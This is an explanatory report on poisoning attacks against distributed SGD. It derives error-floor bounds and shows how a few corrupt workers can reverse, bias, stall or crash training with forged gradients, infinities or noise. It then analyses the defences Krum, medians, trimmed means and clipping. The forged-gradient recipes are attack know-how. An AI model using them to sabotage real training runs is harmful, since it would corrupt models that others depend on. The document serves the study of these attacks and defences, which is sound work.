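# Poisoning attacks on distributed gradient estimators: how corrupt gradients from a few workers can stop SGD from converging

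## What does distributed SGD need from the gradients its workers send?

In a poisoning attack on distributed gradient estimators, an attacker tries to spoil the training of a machine learning model by sending false gradients from some of the computers that share the work. Training a large model takes more computation than one machine can supply, so many machines, called workers, each estimate how the model should change (the gradient), and a central server combines their estimates into a single update. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), tolerates random error in the workers' estimates well but tolerates systematic error much less well, and an attacker who controls a few workers can introduce systematic error.

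"Poisoning" here means a gradient attack, in which a worker sends a vector of the attacker's choosing instead of the gradient it should have computed. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training examples or labels, and the workers then compute their gradients as prescribed. Usage varies. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, a primer on the field, groups machines that have corrupt data with those that misbehave arbitrarily, and *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) also lists poisoning attacks among the failures that a robust system should survive.

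### One round of training

A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector x with d entries. The loss Q(x) measures how badly the model performs with those parameters, on average over the data, and training is a search for an x with low loss. The gradient g = ∇Q(x) lists the slope of the loss along each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the opposite way:

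xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γgₜ

where γ is the step size, also called the learning rate. Computing g exactly would take a pass through all the training data at every step. SGD uses the gradient on a small random sample, a mini-batch, and accepts the resulting error.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes a distributed version of SGD that trains in synchronous rounds. In each round, the server broadcasts the current parameters x to all n workers. Each honest worker, meaning one that follows the protocol, draws its own mini-batch and returns an estimate Vᵢ of the gradient. If a worker's vector doesn't arrive, the server uses a zero vector instead. The server then combines the n vectors into one with an aggregation rule F, which in ordinary training is the average, and changes x by −γF(V₁, …, Vₙ).

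Each Vᵢ is a gradient estimator, a random vector computed from a sample of data to estimate the true gradient g. It is unbiased if its average over all the samples the worker might have drawn equals the true gradient, E[Vᵢ] = g. This holds when the worker draws examples uniformly at random from the full data. A single estimate can still be far from g, and the variance σ² = E‖Vᵢ − g‖² is the average squared distance between them.

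The case for using many workers rests on what averaging does to that variance. The squared error of the average is

E‖(1/n) Σᵢ (Vᵢ − g)‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E⟨Vᵢ − g, Vⱼ − g⟩

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product of two vectors. If the workers sample independently and without bias, every term with i ≠ j is zero, because the deviation of one worker is as likely to offset that of another as to reinforce it. The n remaining terms equal σ² each, so the total is nσ²/n² = σ²/n. With σ² = 1, ten workers bring the variance down to 0.1 and a hundred bring it down to 0.01. A larger mini-batch has the same effect inside one worker, since its gradient is itself an average over examples: as Blanchard and colleagues note, the typical deviation falls with the square root of the batch size.

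If every estimate also contains the same extra vector b, averaging does not remove it, because the average of n copies of b is b. Adding workers therefore gives the server a more precise estimate of g + b, not of the true gradient g.

### Workers that may send anything

A worker that violates these assumptions is called Byzantine, a term from research on fault-tolerant computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) imagines generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a common plan by messenger, while some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". A Byzantine worker may likewise send any vector, whether its hardware is failing or an attacker controls it. A guarantee against Byzantine workers therefore covers every cause of failure, though it may require extra safeguards against behaviour that no accidental fault would produce.

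The Byzantine generals have no trusted centre, so a traitor can send "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unsigned messages, no procedure works unless more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Distributed SGD avoids this difficulty because every worker reports to one server, which alone decides. But combining gradients is harder than choosing between two plans. The generals can take a majority vote, which a few traitors can tip only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan is a bad one. Honest gradients scatter in d dimensions around the true gradient, and the server combines gradients in every round, so a distortion small enough to pass for ordinary scatter can accumulate over thousands of rounds.

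The usual threat model assumes that f of the n workers are Byzantine and collude as a single omniscient attacker, who sees every honest gradient and knows the aggregation rule before choosing what to send. Damaskinos and colleagues also grant the attacker the full training set and unlimited computing power. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, since a guarantee that holds against an omniscient attacker also holds against any weaker one. However, an attack that needs omniscience may be impossible for an intruder who has broken into a single machine.

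The attacker's powers are limited in three ways. The server is honest, and the attacker cannot alter it. A Byzantine worker cannot impersonate an honest one, because the server knows which worker sent each vector and accepts one vector per worker per round. The generals' problem with unsigned messages rests on similar assumptions, that the receiver of a message knows its sender and can notice when a message is missing. The honest workers also form a majority. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026), for instance, requires f < n/2. If half the workers were corrupt, they could behave exactly as honest workers with a different loss would, and the server would have no grounds for preferring either group.

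Real software does not enforce these limits by default. Damaskinos and colleagues built their system on the machine learning framework TensorFlow, which at the time let any machine in a cluster run arbitrary operations on any other. A single corrupt worker could have kept overwriting the shared parameters without forging a gradient. They had to patch TensorFlow before the choice of aggregation rule could matter.

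### How much error a step can absorb

Whatever the Byzantine workers send, the server ends up with some vector, and that vector can always be written as g + b, the true gradient plus an error. How large can b be before training stops making progress? The answer needs one assumption about the loss. Q is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, which implies that for any two points x and y

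Q(y) ≤ Q(x) + ⟨∇Q(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

Setting y = x − γ(g + b) gives

Q(y) ≤ Q(x) − γ⟨g, g + b⟩ + (Lγ²/2)‖g + b‖².

If γ is at most 1/L, then Lγ² is at most γ, and the right-hand side is no larger than

Q(x) + (γ/2)(−2⟨g, g + b⟩ + ‖g + b‖²).

Expanding the bracket makes the products of g and b cancel and leaves −‖g‖² + ‖b‖². So each step changes the loss by at most

−γ‖g‖²/2 + γ‖b‖²/2.

The loss is certain to fall as long as the error b is shorter than the gradient g, because g + b then makes an acute angle with g. Once the error is as long as the gradient, an attacker who controls b can set it to −g and cancel the step, or reverse the step with a longer b. This becomes easier as training proceeds, because gradients shrink as the model approaches a minimum, while the attacker's error need not.

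Suppose next that ‖b‖ never exceeds some number B. Let Q₀ be the starting loss and Q∗ the lowest value the loss can take. Adding up the inequality over T steps, and using the fact that the total fall in loss cannot exceed Q₀ − Q∗, shows that the average of ‖g‖² over the T steps is at most

2(Q₀ − Q∗)/(γT) + B².

As training continues, the first term goes to zero but the second does not, so B is an error floor. Once the gradient is smaller than B, training is no longer guaranteed to make progress, however long it runs. The derivation uses no probability, so it holds for any sequence of errors within the bound, including one that an omniscient attacker chooses anew at every step.

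Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, proved a more general form of this result. They were studying engineering shortcuts such as gradient compression, which saves bandwidth but distorts the update, rather than attacks. In their version, noise with mean zero and variance σ² adds a separate term, γLσ², to the bound, which becomes γLσ²/n for the average of n independent honest workers. Smaller steps and more workers both shrink this term, because errors that point in different directions at different times largely cancel. A persistent bias doesn't cancel, because it points the same way at every step. Halving γ halves both the damage and the progress per step, so the B² term stays the same.

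Descent can actually reach this floor, so it is not an artefact of a loose proof. Ajalloeian and Stich point out that if the bias b is a constant vector, descent stops where g = −b, and the squared gradient there is exactly ‖b‖². They also ran SGD on a ten-dimensional least-squares problem with artificial noise and bias. When the bias was small relative to the noise, the noise determined how close SGD came to the minimum, and the bias made a visible difference only when they removed the noise. A large bias outweighed the noise. Bias that shrinks in proportion to the gradient is less harmful. If ‖b‖² is at most m‖g‖² for some m below 1, the bias only slows training and creates no floor.

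In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) also reduce the effect of colluding workers to a single error vector, and they express some surprise at how little this loses. For strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones) and honest workers that send exact gradients of their own data, the reduction yields the best final error that any algorithm can guarantee, up to a constant factor, if the aggregation rule is suitable and there are few enough Byzantine workers. It does lose something when the gradients are noisy, because a server can then do better by tracking which worker sent what. The bound of Ruan and colleagues for noisy gradients under robust aggregation has the same overall form as the one above: a term that vanishes with T, a noise term divided by the number of honest workers, and a floor. Part of their floor comes from noise that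 averaging would have removed, because forged vectors can be hard to tell apart from the scattered honest ones and can introduce a bias.

### An honest baseline and three ways to fail

A model with one parameter illustrates all this. Let Q(x) = x²/2, so the gradient at x is x, the minimum is at 0 and L = 1. Ten honest workers each send the exact gradient, and the server averages them. Training starts at x = 1 with a step size of 0.1. Each step multiplies x by 0.9, so after 50 steps x = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. With B = 0, the inequality bounds the average squared gradient over the run by 2 × 0.5/(0.1 × 50) = 0.2, and the actual average is about 0.105.

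If each worker's gradient has independent noise of variance 1, x fluctuates around 0, typically by about 0.07. Reducing the step size to 0.01 cuts this to about 0.02 but requires roughly ten times as many steps. A constant bias of 0.5 in the server's combined update, however, makes x converge to −0.5 at either step size.

In this last case, SGD stalls at the error floor. The stall is easy to mistake for success because the true gradient and the bias cancel at x = −0.5, so the server computes an update of zero. A convergence test based only on update size would wrongly indicate that training had finished.

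Divergence, in which the loss grows without limit, is the more conspicuous failure. An attacker can easily cause it when nothing caps the error. If the attacker can make b equal to −3x in the same example, each step multiplies x by 1.2, and after 50 steps x is about 9,100. A cap on the error does not always prevent divergence. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a loss that is curved near zero and equals |x| further out, with a constant bias of −2. To the right of x = 1, the true gradient is 1 but the server receives −1, so every step moves x further from the minimum. The inequality still holds, since the squared gradient of 1 is below B² = 4, but it limits only the gradient, and the loss can keep growing. A capped error cannot cause divergence if the loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires ‖g‖² to be at least 2μ(Q − Q∗) for some μ > 0. A bias of at most B then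 leaves the final loss no more than about B²/(2μ) above the minimum, apart from noise. For x²/2, where μ = 1, a bias of 0.5 gives a limit of 0.125, which is exactly the loss at x = −0.5.

Training can also converge to a poor model, because the loss of a neural network has many points where the gradient vanishes, and some are worse than others. If the parameters are near the ridge between a deep valley of the loss and a shallow one, a slight push from an attacker can decide which valley the descent enters. The attacker can then behave honestly for the rest of the run while the gradient falls to zero. Damaskinos and colleagues therefore separate two standards of protection. Weak Byzantine resilience means that training reaches some flat region of the loss, which the attacker may have had a large part in choosing. Strong resilience is meant to bring training to a state that it could have reached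 with no attacker present, and a bound on the average gradient cannot establish that.

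## How can one corrupt worker take over an averaged gradient?

Plain averaging does not limit the error a Byzantine worker can add to the server's update. The worker's vector counts for only 1/n of the average, but the worker can compensate by sending a longer vector. Blanchard and colleagues turned this observation into a lemma about linear rules, which multiply each worker's vector by a fixed number and add the results.

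### The lemma on linear rules

Let the server compute

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where none of the weights λᵢ is zero. Averaging is the case in which every weight equals 1/n. The lemma states that for any vector U, a single Byzantine worker can make F equal U, whatever the honest workers send.

The proof takes one line. Number the workers so that the Byzantine one comes last, and let it send

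Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ.

The server multiplies the forged vector by its weight, λₙ, and adds the honest workers' weighted gradients. These cancel the terms the corrupt worker subtracted, leaving U, the vector it chose. If the server averages, every weight is 1/n, so the forged vector is nU minus the sum of the honest gradients.

The attacker can repeat this in every round with a new U. Besides preventing convergence, it can give the model any parameters z by setting U = (xₜ − z)/γ, which makes the server's next step land exactly on z. The TensorFlow patch of Damaskinos and colleagues stopped workers from overwriting the shared parameters directly, but under averaging, a worker can still overwrite them by sending a forged gradient.

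*RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes the case U = 0, in which the corrupt worker sends the negative of the sum of the other workers' gradients. The gradients cancel, so the server learns nothing from the data. In the paper's version of SGD, the server also adds the gradient of a penalty term that it computes itself, so the model drifts towards the parameters that minimize the penalty.

Changing the weights does not help much. If the server cuts a worker's weight from 1/10 to 1/1,000, the worker needs a vector about a hundred times longer to get the same result. Only a weight of exactly zero stops it, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server would need a way to detect which worker is Byzantine. If the server guesses wrongly and gives an honest worker zero weight, the rule is still linear in the remaining vectors, and the lemma applies to them. The lemma no longer applies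 if the server chooses its weights after seeing the vectors, because the rule is then no longer linear. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, does this by selecting a single vector close to many of the others.

Repeating the computation to find the corrupt worker would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. Blanchard and colleagues consider this classical method of fault tolerance, in which several machines do the same computation and compare results. All the workers would have to compute the same gradient from the same data. If the workers instead vote on a proposed update without recomputing it, they cannot tell whether it came from real data.

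### Ten workers, one of them corrupt

The one-parameter model from the previous section, with Q(x) = x²/2 and a step size of 0.1, can show how forged vectors affect a whole run. With ten honest workers, x fell from 1 to about 0.005 in 50 steps. Now suppose that one of the ten is corrupt and the other nine send the true gradient, x.

If the corrupt worker sends −19x, the average is (9x − 19x)/10 = −x, the opposite of the true gradient. Each step then multiplies x by 1.1, so x grows from 1 to about 117 after 50 steps. The loss rises from 0.5 to about 6,900, and anyone monitoring the loss would notice within a few rounds.

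If the corrupt worker sends the constant −5 instead, the average is (9x − 5)/10, which is zero at x = 5/9, so training settles there rather than at 0. The loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.15 and levels off, as it would in a healthy run. The attacker can also make training settle at any chosen point z by sending the constant −9z.

In the previous section, a constant bias of 0.5 moved the resting point by 0.5. Here it moves slightly more, by 5/9, because the corrupt worker also does not send its honest gradient, so the pull towards the minimum is only nine-tenths as strong.

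### When the average changes direction

The −19x attack is one case of a general calculation. Suppose that f of the n workers each send −c times the true gradient g, while the n − f honest workers send g itself. The average is then

((n − f) − fc)g/n

and it points the wrong way when c exceeds (n − f)/f. With one corrupt worker in 20, the threshold is 19. With four in 20, it is 4. Adding honest workers raises the threshold but never removes it, since the attacker can always choose a larger c.

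Below the threshold, this attack only slows training. If four workers in 20 send −2g, the average is 0.4g, so training moves in the right direction at 40% of its normal speed. If they send −g instead, it moves at 60%. The error in the average shrinks along with the gradient, so it creates no error floor. The attack with the constant −5 has no such threshold, because any nonzero constant vector shifts the point where training settles, by an amount that depends on the vector's length.

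### What the attacker has to know

The forged vector in the lemma's proof requires an omniscient attacker. In a real cluster, the corrupt worker would have to intercept the other workers' messages and still reply in time.

Under averaging, however, a worker that sees nothing can do almost as well. Suppose it draws an honest mini-batch, computes its own estimate ĝ of the gradient and sends nU − (n − 1)ĝ. The server's average is then

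U + (m − ĝ)(n − 1)/n

where m is the average of the n − 1 honest gradients. Since m and ĝ both estimate g without bias, their difference has mean zero. If each honest gradient has variance σ², the unwanted term has variance σ²(n − 1)/n, slightly less than the noise in a single honest gradient. The server therefore follows the attacker's chosen direction about as accurately as one machine running ordinary SGD follows the true gradient. The attacker needs only the number of workers and access to the same kind of data as the others.

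A reversal attack requires even less information. The attacker needs only a rough estimate of the gradient and an upper limit on the number of honest workers. An upper limit is enough because overshooting the threshold only makes the attack stronger. To send a constant vector, the attacker needs to know only how many parameters the model has. But to make the model settle at a particular point, it must know the gradient there.

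An attacker can also stop training without knowing the data by sending random noise, even though the noise has mean zero. SGD tolerates noise of bounded variance, but here the attacker chooses the variance. If the corrupt worker in the ten-worker example sends noise with a standard deviation of 200, x fluctuates around 0 at a typical distance of about 4.8, which is farther from 0 than where it started. Smaller steps would reduce the fluctuation, but the attacker can respond by increasing the noise.

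### Infinite and undefined values

Li and colleagues also list a cruder attack, in which the corrupt worker sends an infinite value. Computers store most gradients as floating-point numbers, a format that includes infinity and NaN ("not a number"), which represents undefined results such as infinity minus infinity. A single infinite term makes a sum infinite or NaN, and a single NaN makes it NaN, however many honest gradients the sum includes.

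The damage also spreads to the honest workers. A NaN in one coordinate of the average makes the corresponding parameter NaN, and the server broadcasts that parameter to every worker. When the honest workers use it in the next round, they typically get NaN for the loss and for most of the gradient. From then on they send useless vectors too, and training cannot recover unless the server restores an earlier copy of the model.

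Even a weight of zero gives no protection, because zero times infinity is NaN in floating-point arithmetic. The server has to discard the vector before doing any arithmetic with it, which takes only a simple check that every entry is finite. The check is useful even without an attacker, since an honest worker can produce an infinity by accident when a number exceeds the limit of its format (65,504 in the common 16-bit format). But an attacker can pass the check by sending a very large finite number.

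### Capping the length of gradients

Another defence is for the server to shorten any vector longer than some cap C to length C before averaging. This rule is not linear, so the lemma does not apply. With the cap, the f corrupt workers together can shift the average by at most a fixed amount.

If the honest gradients are exact and shorter than C, they add up to a vector of length (n − f)‖g‖, and the corrupt workers' vectors add up to a length of at most fC. The attacker can cancel the honest gradients only when

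‖g‖ ≤ fC/(n − f).

The right-hand side is an error floor. In the ten-worker example, a cap of 1 changes the attacker's −5 to −1, so training settles at 1/9 instead of 5/9. The cap also stops the −19x attack from driving x to infinity, but the model still settles in the wrong place.

A lower cap reduces how far the attack can move the resting point, but it also shortens honest gradients. With a cap of 0.1, the same attack moves the resting point by only about 0.011, but x takes 113 rounds to fall from 1 to 0.1, compared with 22 when every worker is honest and there is no cap.

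Noise makes the trade-off worse. Near a minimum, an honest vector consists mostly of noise and has a length of roughly σ. A cap below σ shortens it by a factor of about C/σ, including the small part of it that points along the true gradient. The honest workers then contribute about (n − f)‖g‖C/σ in the right direction, and the attacker can set up to fC against it. Progress can stop once ‖g‖ falls to about

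fσ/(n − f)

and C no longer appears in the formula. Lowering the cap further only slows training. The floor is not necessarily high, since one corrupt worker in 100 gives about a hundredth of σ, and larger mini-batches reduce σ itself. But it does not disappear, however long training runs.

The server could instead limit the length of the combined update, but this is a much weaker defence if it still averages. The corrupt worker may already have determined the direction of the average, and shortening it doesn't change that direction. In the ten-worker example, suppose the server rescales every combined update to length 1. The −19x attack still pushes x away from the minimum, but by only 0.1 per step, so after 50 steps x is 6 instead of 117.

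Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, therefore combine this rescaling with robust rules instead of averaging. Their proof requires a limit on the distance between the server's vector and the honest workers' average, which plain averaging cannot provide. Even with a robust rule, their guarantee has an error floor when the honest workers hold different data.

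They also tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with three of 20 workers reversing the sign of their gradients. Rescaling brought accuracy to about 86%, compared with 76.5 to 78.8% for ordinary steps of constant size. Their method also reduces the step size over time, which probably explains part of the gain, since ordinary updates with the same kind of reduction reached 81.8%.

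### Experiments on plain averaging

The lemma shows that an attack exists. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of their preprint, added experiments to see what an attack does to a neural network. The paper's peer reviews, published by NIPS, give some of the details. The model was a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. The datasets included MNIST, with 60,000 images, and spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails for training spam filters. Each honest worker used a mini-batch of only three examples.

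In the main comparison, a third of the workers were Byzantine. In the Gaussian attack, they sent random vectors from a bell-shaped distribution. In the omniscient attack, they had a good estimate of the true gradient and sent its opposite, multiplied by a large factor. With a third of the workers corrupt, any factor above 2 reverses the average. Under attack, training converged with Krum but not with averaging. With no corrupt workers, averaging did better than Krum.

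The NIPS reviewers doubted how much this established. One objected that both datasets fit easily on a single machine, so the experiments simulated distributed training on problems that did not need it. The reviewer also noted that one experiment measured the error at round 500, when even workers using mini-batches of 100 would not have completed a pass through the training set. These objections are fair and limit what the experiments show about large models, but the lemma does not depend on the size of the model or the data.

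Another reviewer argued that averaging would remain competitive at realistic failure rates, because Krum showed its advantage only once a third of the workers were Byzantine. This is reasonable for accidental faults that produce vectors of ordinary length, but much less convincing for attackers, because one corrupt worker can send a longer vector and shift the average as much as a third of the workers would with ordinary ones.

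Later tests measured the damage. An undated page by a software developer, *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, lists MNIST results under a Gaussian attack that it credits to the Krum paper. Plain averaging has an accuracy of 9.8% there, against 90.9% for Krum. MNIST has ten digits, so 9.8% is no better than guessing. A model that answered "zero" for every image would also score exactly 9.8%, because 980 of the 10,000 standard test images are zeros. The page is a weak source, but its result is what we would expect from the lemma.

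In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on averaging with different data and a different training method. They trained a model to classify 67,557 positions from the board game Connect-4 into three classes, using ten workers, two of them corrupt. The starting model, fitted without the other workers' gradients, classified 66.8% of the test positions correctly. After training with averaged gradients, accuracy fell to 26.8%, below the 33% expected from random guessing. When the server discarded the largest and smallest values in each coordinate before averaging, accuracy rose to 75.1%, about the same as when one machine trained on all the data.

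In each round of the experiment, the server used the combined gradient to correct a loss computed from one machine's data, and then minimised the corrected loss. This method is not plain SGD, so the experiment suggests that the weakness carries over to other methods that rely on an averaged gradient.

Wang and colleagues do not name the attack they used on Connect-4, but for their simulations they define an "omniscient" attack in which each corrupt worker sends −5 times its own gradient, which requires no knowledge of the other workers. They ran the simulations with up to 20% of workers corrupt and tested the attack only against robust rules. Its effect on averaging would have depended on the share of corrupt workers. With 10% corrupt, the multiplier must exceed 9 in size to reverse the average, so training would continue in the right direction at 40% of its normal speed. With 20% corrupt,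 the threshold falls to 4, and the same attack would move the model toward higher loss.

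## What must an aggregation rule guarantee for SGD to converge?

With fixed weights, a single worker can set the server's update to any vector, so a safer rule must use weights that depend on the vectors submitted. The obvious approach is to give more weight to vectors that agree with the others. How well this works depends on how the rule measures agreement and how much the honest gradients differ from one another.

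### Picking the most central vector

One possible rule is for the server to use the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One Byzantine worker can do little against this rule, because a vector far from the honest ones has a large sum and won't be chosen. But two colluding workers can defeat it, as Blanchard and colleagues point out. The point with the smallest sum of squared distances to a set of vectors is their average, so the rule picks the vector nearest the average. One colluder sends a remote vector that moves the average away from the honest vectors, and the other sends a vector equal to the resulting average.

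Two colluders among ten workers can make the server use −10 even if the eight honest workers all send 1. One colluder sends −10 and the other sends −98, which makes the average of the ten numbers −10. The sum of squared distances to the other numbers is 8 × 11² + 88² = 8,712 for the worker that sent −10, and 11² + 99² = 9,922 for each honest worker. The server picks −10 because it has the smallest sum.

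The server could instead examine every group of n − f vectors and use the most compact one. A corrupt vector far from the rest could then no longer help the attack, because the most compact group would exclude it. But the server would have to examine 4,845 groups if four of 20 workers were corrupt, and about 5 × 10²⁰ if 20 of 100 were. Blanchard and colleagues rejected this method as too slow and designed Krum to get a similar effect with less computation.

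### Krum and MultiKrum

Krum ignores the most distant vectors when it measures how central each vector is:

1. For each vector, the server computes the squared distance to every other vector.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the vector's score.
3. It uses the vector with the lowest score as the update and discards the rest.

In the ten-worker example, f is 2, so each score covers the six nearest neighbours. Each honest worker is at distance zero from seven others, so it scores 0. The worker that sent −10 is at distance 11 from its six nearest neighbours, so it scores 6 × 11² = 726. The accomplice at −98 no longer affects either score, because it is not among the six nearest neighbours of any other worker.

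With 20 workers and four corrupt, each Krum score covers a vector's 14 nearest neighbours. At most three of a corrupt vector's neighbours are also corrupt, so at least 11 are honest. Krum selects a corrupt vector only if its score is no higher than that of any honest vector, and each honest vector has 15 other honest vectors among its possible neighbours. A corrupt vector can therefore be selected only if it is close to many honest ones. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, and since it compares every pair of vectors, its computation grows with the square of the number of workers.

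Krum discards all but one of the 20 gradients, so even without an attack its update is about as noisy as a single worker's. MultiKrum keeps more of them by averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores. The preprint by Blanchard and colleagues describes an iterated version, in which the server runs Krum, removes the selected vector and runs it again, as long as n − m > 2f + 2. With 20 workers, four of them corrupt, m can be at most 9. In most later work, the server computes the scores once and averages the m best vectors, and "MultiKrum" below means this simpler version.

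### Medians and trimmed means

Other rules adapt the median, which a minority of extreme values cannot move far. The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values that the workers sent for each parameter and uses the middle one. The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time, but it discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f.

The geometric median treats each gradient as a whole. It is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the received vectors, and it need not be one of those vectors. Because the distances are not squared, each vector pulls on the geometric median with the same strength, however far away it is. In the ten-worker example, the sum is 8 × 11 + 88 = 176 at −10 but only 11 + 99 = 110 at 1, so the colluders fail. There is no formula for the geometric median, but a server can approximate it quickly.

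These rules can distort the update even when every worker is honest. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), whereas the average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, point out an advantage of aggregating each coordinate separately. If a faulty network corrupts one number in every worker's gradient, each in a different place, then every vector contains an arbitrary value, and Krum fails whichever vector it selects. The coordinate-wise median still works because each coordinate has only one bad value.

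They also trained a small neural network on MNIST with 20 workers, six of which sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200. Averaging failed. The geometric median did as well as if there had been no attack, and MultiKrum and the coordinate-wise median were slightly slower. Krum was among the slowest, both in this test and when all the workers were honest. But random vectors of this size are easy to recognise, so the test is weak evidence of how these rules would perform against more careful attackers.

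### Why half is the limit

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a short proof that every rule needs an honest majority. Suppose ten of 20 workers send 0 and the other ten send 1. If only one group is honest, the server should output the value that group sent, since all the honest workers agree on it. But the server receives the same messages whichever group is honest and has to give the same output, so in one of the two cases it is wrong by at least 0.5. If the second group sends a million instead of 1, the error in one case is at least half a million, even though the honest workers still agree.

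To tell the two groups apart, the server would need information from elsewhere, such as trusted data of its own.

When fewer than half the workers are corrupt, the rules differ slightly in how many they tolerate. With 20 workers, the medians have guarantees for up to nine corrupt workers, but Krum's condition 2f + 2 < n allows only eight. Allouah and colleagues removed this difference by including one more neighbour in each Krum score.

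### A guarantee about direction

An honest majority makes protection possible but does not guarantee that training converges. Blanchard and colleagues defined (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, a set of properties of the server's vector F that let them reuse the standard convergence proof for SGD. The definition assumes that the honest gradients are independent, unbiased draws from the same distribution, and it allows the f corrupt vectors to depend on them in any way.

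The main requirement concerns direction. For some angle α below 90°,

⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0

so that, on average over the honest workers' random samples, a step along −F goes downhill. If E[F] is within a distance r of the true gradient g, the inequality holds with sin α = r/‖g‖.

The rule must also limit the size of F, keeping the averages of ‖F‖², ‖F‖³ and ‖F‖⁴ within fixed combinations of the corresponding averages for honest gradients. Otherwise, an attacker could leave the average direction intact and still ruin training with enormous random updates, as in the noise attack on plain averaging.

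Krum meets both requirements if 2f + 2 < n and the honest gradients are accurate enough. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in one coordinate, so that the noise in a whole gradient has a typical length of σ = √d·s. (Blanchard and colleagues write σ for what is here s.) The condition is

η(n, f)·√d·s < ‖g‖

where

η(n, f)² = 2(n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)]/(n − 2f − 2)).

With n = 20 and f = 4, the fraction is 296/10 = 29.6, so η² = 2 × 45.6 = 91.2 and η is about 9.55. A model with a million parameters has √d = 1,000, so the noise per coordinate must be below about ‖g‖/9,550. Taken over all coordinates, the noise vector must be less than about a tenth as long as the gradient.

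Larger mini-batches can achieve this, but if the noise from a single training example is ten times as long as the gradient, each worker needs a batch of more than 9,120 examples. The required batch size quadruples each time the gradient's length halves.

The guarantee therefore stops holding as training approaches a solution. The convergence theorem of Blanchard and colleagues assumes that the noise condition holds everywhere, and concludes that the gradient goes to zero. But the condition usually fails near a minimum, because sampling noise remains as the gradient vanishes. They therefore take the theorem to show that training reaches a basin in which ‖g‖ is at most ησ. Inside the basin, Byzantine workers may be able to exploit the noise and bias the server's choice. In the one-parameter model, where the gradient is x, the basin stretches from −9.55 to 9.55 when σ = 1. The earlier example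 runs, which began at x = 1, would have started inside it.

An attack may still fail when the guarantee no longer holds, and η is probably larger than it needs to be. One reason is that the proof adds up an error for every worker that Krum might select, although Krum selects only one. Even with no corrupt workers, the formula gives η = 6.3 for n = 20. The condition becomes stricter as the system grows. With 100 workers, 20 of them corrupt, η is about 36.

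Xie and colleagues proved the same kind of resilience for the medians. For the coordinate-wise median, η is only √(n − f), which is 4 for 20 workers with four corrupt and about 8.9 for 100 workers with 20 corrupt. For the geometric median, η is about 10.7 and 23.9 in the same two cases. These rules have basins too, because in all the conditions the noise is fixed while the gradient shrinks.

### A guarantee about distance

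Allouah and colleagues replaced this probabilistic guarantee with a simpler one, which compares the rule's error with the spread of the honest vectors. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all vectors V₁, …, Vₙ and every group S of n − f workers,

‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σᵢ∈S ‖Vᵢ − V̄_S‖²

where V̄_S is the average of the group. The inequality must hold for every such group because the server does not know which one is honest. It involves no assumption about how the honest workers obtained their gradients.

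If the honest workers agree exactly, the right-hand side is zero and the rule must output their common vector. Averaging fails this test for every finite κ. For rules that pass, a smaller κ means a smaller worst-case error. But κ limits only the total length of the error, so an attacker may be able to concentrate the error in a few coordinates. A rule called Bulyan is designed to fix this weakness.

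This definition fits directly into the biased-descent inequality from the start of the report, in which a step changes the loss by at most −γ‖g‖²/2 + γ‖b‖²/2. Let V̄ be the average of the honest gradients. The server's error then has two parts:

b = (F − V̄) + (V̄ − g)

The difference V̄ − g is ordinary sampling noise with mean zero, and small steps largely average it out. An attacker can influence F − V̄ and may be able to point it the same way in every round. Its expected squared length is at most κσ². Repeating the earlier calculation with expected values shows that the average of ‖g‖² over T steps is at most

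2(Q₀ − Q∗)/(γT) + κσ² + a noise term proportional to γ.

Long training with small steps therefore leaves an error floor of κσ².

Larger mini-batches lower this floor because they reduce σ². Momentum, a running average of each worker's past gradients, may lower it too. Unlike in ordinary distributed SGD, adding workers doesn't help if the corrupt share stays the same, because the usual bounds on κ depend only on f/n. If honest workers hold different data, their gradients differ even without noise, which adds to the spread that κ multiplies.

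A simple attack on the coordinate-wise median shows that the floor is real and not just a product of the proof. In the one-parameter model, suppose 16 honest workers have bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, and four corrupt workers send huge negative numbers. The median of the 20 values is then the midpoint between the sixth and seventh smallest honest values, on average about 0.32σ below the true gradient. Training stalls near x = 0.32σ instead of 0. With 2,000 workers, 400 of them corrupt, it stalls in the same place, whereas the average of the 1,600 honest gradients would have a typical error of only 0.025σ.

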